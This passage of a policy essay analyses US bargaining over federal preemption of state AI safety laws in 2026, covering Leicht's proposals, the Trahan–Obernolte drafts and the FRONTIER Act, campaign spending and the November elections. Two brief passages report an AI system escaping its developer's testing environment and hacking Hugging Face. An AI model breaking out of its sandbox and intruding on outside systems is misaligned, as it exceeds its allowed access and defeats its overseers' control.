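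Leicht wanted the talks to start in private because a safety group that negotiated openly would anger its allies even if the deal fell through, and might look desperate. He suggested that groups with many allies voice mild objections in public while telling congressional offices that they wouldn't fight the bill. This advice is risky because a group's endorsement is valuable only if people trust the group, and few would trust one they had caught doing this.

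### Why Leicht thought safety groups should hurry

Leicht expected AI to become a major political issue and this to weaken safety groups. Voters were starting to worry about AI's effects on their jobs and children, but hardly at all about catastrophic risks from advanced models, and politicians would follow the voters. Safety groups might gain ground on their old opponents in the industry, but the dispute between them would become a small part of AI politics.

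Leicht also thought campaign money would isolate AI safety groups. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just launched Leading the Future with an initial $100 million. Leicht imagined its staff calling congressional offices, mentioning the money, and listing the AI safety groups to avoid. He thought most offices would comply because few voters would notice. The same call about a child-safety group would probably fail, because voters care about children. Child-safety groups might then decide that AI safety groups attracted trouble and stop inviting them to meetings.

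Safety groups hoped for help from the child-safety groups and unions that had joined them against the ten-year ban. Those allies had joined because each had state laws it wanted to protect, and Leicht thought it would be much harder to get them to work for rules on advanced models. If safety groups added a clause on model testing to a child-safety bill, and the sponsors later had to cut something to get the bill passed, they would probably cut the testing clause. The child-safety groups would have little reason to stop them.

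Some safety advocates wanted to wait for the November 2026 elections, hoping that Democrats would win. Leicht replied that a partisan bill would still be unlikely to pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. He added that AI models would be more capable and AI politics more partisan by the time the new Congress met in January 2027.

A week later Leicht told the industry's allies in the Trump administration that they needed a deal too. He argued that they had money and expertise but no large bloc of voters, so they got their way mainly on issues most voters ignored. As AI became a bigger issue, they would have to fight populists in their own party. If Leicht was right about both sides, each had a reason to settle early, but each could also read his argument as a reason to wait for the other to weaken.

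### Why the main safety groups preferred to wait

The best-known safety groups did wait. Leicht describes their reasoning as he understands it in *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay. They expected the industry to offer more to escape state laws as more states passed them and more voters cared about AI. They had also built a very broad alliance against the ten-year ban, and most of its members would never give up state laws for narrow rules on advanced models. Leicht disagrees with this strategy but doesn't think it unreasonable.

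Without a deal, the groups would keep the state laws they already had, but the Trump administration was trying to undermine those laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that the president has no power to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is probably right, but the lawsuits could still succeed, and a state that needs broadband money might weaken its own law.

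Suppose a safety group values the state laws at 40 and the federal rules on offer at 70, so trading the first for the second leaves it 30 better off. If it refuses, Congress might later pass the same federal rules and leave the state laws alone, which would be worth 110. The group might also lose the state laws and get nothing, or keep the state laws and get nothing more. If the chance of losing them is 10 per cent, the group should refuse only if the chance of getting both is above about 49 per cent. If the chance of losing them is 30 per cent, the chance of getting both has to be above 60 per cent.

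Leicht and the groups that preferred to wait disagree mostly about these probabilities. The example leaves out the harm that unregulated models might do while everyone waits, which makes waiting look better than it should.

### What each side could deliver

Neither side in this bargain could pass a law, whereas in the invented case the research group can publish its endorsement and the developer can sign the contract. Safety groups could endorse a bill, stop running advertisements against it, and reassure legislators who trusted them. Companies could stop lobbying against safety rules and ask the president to sign. Leicht admitted that the bill could easily fail in Congress even if everyone kept their word.

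Nobody could speak for a whole side, either. Anthropic helps fund Public First, which campaigns for stricter regulation, while Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz fund its main opponent. If one company promised to support federal rules, another could still lobby against them.

Even if one bill contained both halves of the trade, the industry's half would be more secure. Companies could largely enforce preemption themselves, by citing it in court when a state tries to apply its own law. Federal safety rules depend on officials to write regulations, approve auditors and sue companies, and an unsympathetic administration could neglect that work. Safety groups would therefore lose the state laws at once and might wait a long time for a replacement.

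Safety groups that accepted broad preemption would also be trading away state laws that matter to other groups. When Common Sense Media settled with OpenAI, other children's groups complained that it had given up families' right to sue without asking them. Unions and child-safety groups would have the same complaint about a safety group that accepted preemption. Leicht suggested that Congress could deal with child safety in a separate bill, but that bill might never pass, so a child-safety group would be unwise to give up a state law in exchange for it.

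### The June draft and the advertisements against Trahan

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It closely resembled the proposed trade, but there is no public sign that any developer or safety group had promised to support it. The draft was therefore an offer from legislators, not a bargain between developers and safety groups.

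For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three.

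In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. They would also have had to report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and the center would have received $100 million a year for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required audits of the largest developers twice a year. Many of the draft's other safety provisions came from the state laws it would have displaced, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The audits and the money were therefore much of what safety groups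 stood to gain.

The main groups rejected it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court against other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

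A few days before Trahan released the draft, ARI started running advertisements in her home state of Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Leicht says the advertisements linked preemption to murders and school shootings, ignored the draft's safety rules, and in one case showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. He doubts the draft would have passed anyway, but worries that other legislators who are willing to make hard trade-offs will expect the same treatment.

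His worry is reasonable. Still, ARI was asking Trahan for something specific that she could do, so she could end the threat from its campaign by changing the bill. She has since changed it a great deal. The candlelight vigil is harder to defend. If safety groups attack a legislator this way over a bill that would do some of what they want, she may wonder what she would have to offer to get their support.

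### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which reworks part of the June draft. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) has the full text. The bill would preempt state law only on developer disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, and only where these concern catastrophic risk. States could still enforce laws that protect children and general laws that don't target AI developers. California's chatbot law would therefore probably survive, as would the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on general laws. A private testing contract like the one in the invented case should also survive.

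But the July bill drops the three-year limit on preemption and sets no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the kind of laws the preemption is meant to cover. The bill's wording is a little odd for this purpose, because it forbids states to impose "new" obligations, and lawyers could argue about whether the duties in an existing law are new.

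The safety rules are stronger than SB 53 in several ways. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed auditor and show it unredacted records at any time. If the auditor found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, and disobeying would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. Unlike under SB 53, loss of control over a model would count as a reportable incident even if nobody got hurt.

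The bill also has weaknesses from a safety group's perspective. The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer can claim enormous benefits, such as a cure for cancer. The secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so if the secretary refused, not even the president could do it. State attorneys general could sue over violations, but their cases would stop if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. An administration could perhaps protect a developer by suing first and settling for very little.

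The table compares the June draft and the July bill with the outline of a new version that Trahan published on 19 November.

| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Laws less protective than the federal one |
| How long | Three years | No end date | Not yet clear |
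| Audits | Twice a year for the largest developers | Yearly for large developers, continuing assessment for the very largest | Also covers AI systems that help to build new models |
| Obernolte's position | Co-author | Co-author | Had not agreed to the changes |

Safety groups liked the July bill much better. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Encode AI, an advocacy group, said it was "meaningfully better" than the draft. These comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and ARI does not appear in it. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) praised the bill but wanted Congress to keep the state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. That request is sensible because the bill gives officials 180 days to write the main regulations,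 and they may well be late.

It is hard to say why the bill improved. Trahan's office credits seven weeks of outside comments. The ARI campaign may have made her more eager to satisfy groups willing to talk, as in the Staples case. The sponsors were also reacting to events. Representative Erin Houchin mentions an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, apparently the OpenAI system that hacked Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

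The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action as of early September. The Senate was working on a separate bill. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called that bill the most likely route to a law that year, but the talks on it were already in trouble.

### What the campaign money bought

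According to published figures, Leading the Future and Public First together spent at least $117 million on the 2026 elections. Leicht describes ARI as connected to Public First's network.

The two sides fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Public First supported Alex Bores. Leicht puts the spending for Bores at $19 million, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, so it is unclear whether either side's money changed the result. Leicht thinks the fight did some harm, because politicians learned that taking any position on AI could bring many hostile advertisements in their next campaign.

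There is no public evidence that either network offered to spend, or to stop spending, in return for a safety commitment from a developer. Both were trying to influence who would write the laws. Leicht's proposal did include a sort of truce, in which safety groups would accept preemption and Leading the Future would have less reason to attack them. Donors could legally agree to this if they did not involve candidates. But Brockman's donation was personal, so a deal with him would not bind OpenAI unless the company also signed.

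Here the developer, Anthropic, gave money to the outside group, Public First, whereas in the invented case the outside group supported the developer. Nothing suggests that Public First promised Anthropic gentler treatment. But a group that relies on a developer's donations will find it hard to threaten that developer, and other companies may suspect the group of working for a rival.

Safety groups may get much more money. Leicht expects many employees of AI developers to become rich when their companies go public, and he wants them to fund several safety groups with different politics, including some that would consider accepting preemption in exchange for federal safety rules. Those groups would give legislators like Trahan someone to negotiate with. But having several groups would also make it easier for the industry to find one that asks for very little, which would weaken the others'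 bargaining position.

### How the elections changed the bargaining

In November 2026 Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships and the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas and Ohio, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

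This made it much less risky for safety groups to go without a deal. National Law Review now considers it far less likely that Congress will preempt state AI laws, because most Democrats want federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. More states also have governors who might sign new safety laws. Without a deal, the industry now faces more state laws, so companies should be willing to offer more for preemption than they were in 2025.

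On 19 November Trahan took most of the preemption out of her bill. Under her new outline, states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her outline gives safety groups nearly everything they asked for and the industry almost nothing. Companies would have to obey the federal law and every stricter state law, and courts would have to decide what counts as stricter.

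Trahan may intend the outline as an opening position, although she hasn't said so. If it is her final offer, it is no longer a trade, and she will have to find the votes without the industry's help.

She would need many Republican votes. Even if every Democratic senator voted for the bill, it would need four Republicans to reach 60. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him, which would take every Democrat plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump will be president until January 2029, and his administration has opposed even modest safety laws. In February 2026 the White House told a Republican leader in Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring published safety plans and incident reports. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, but it later failed.

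### Whose predictions have held up

Leicht was too pessimistic about interest in advanced AI. He doubted that alarming incidents would help safety groups much, but within a week of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked Hugging Face, members of both parties were citing the escape as a reason to regulate. Since the election, more than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety, and House Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. If politicians were going to forget about catastrophic risk once AI became a big issue, we should have seen some sign of it by now.

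He may still be right about which bills pass. National Law Review rates children's online safety and chip export controls as the most likely to pass. If Congress passes those two and never gets to rules for advanced models, that would fit his theory well.

The campaign money doesn't seem to have isolated safety groups so far. Six House members signed on to the FRONTIER Act while Leading the Future was spending heavily. Leicht had predicted in his message to the industry's allies that the group's tactics would work less well on AI than on cryptocurrency, because voters care more about AI. But he also reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a stand on AI, and legislators who stayed quiet out of fear would be hard to count.

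His doubts about alliances now look weaker. The alliance has stopped Congress from overriding state laws for more than a year, and in that time Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring outside audits. But he never denied that the alliance was good at blocking legislation, and it hasn't yet gotten a federal safety law passed.

The groups that waited predicted that the terms would improve, and on paper they have improved a lot. The July bill had stronger audits and narrower preemption than the June draft, though it dropped the time limit, and the November outline barely touches state laws. But these are offers from legislators, and neither the industry nor the president has agreed to any of them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on a 1 December panel Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, was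 still asking for a single national standard.

In the invented example, even a group that sees no risk of losing the state laws needs a 43 per cent chance of the better outcome to justify waiting. With Trump in office until 2029, the real chance is probably lower for the next two years. But the required chance falls to 14 per cent if the group values the state laws at 60 instead of 40. Every strong state law that passes makes waiting more reasonable, which is a good reason to work on state laws whatever happens in Congress.

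Safety groups might still be wise not to rule out preemption entirely. It is one of the few things they could offer that the Trump administration clearly wants. The administration has sought it through an executive order, a proposed framework for Congress and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. Safety groups could attach conditions to the offer. For example, a federal law could displace state laws only once the federal auditors were at work, and let the state laws return if the government stopped enforcing the federal one. On the same panel, Butler suggested that Congress instead match the strongest protections any state has passed. Companies would then have something close to a single standard, and safety groups would lose very little by agreeing.
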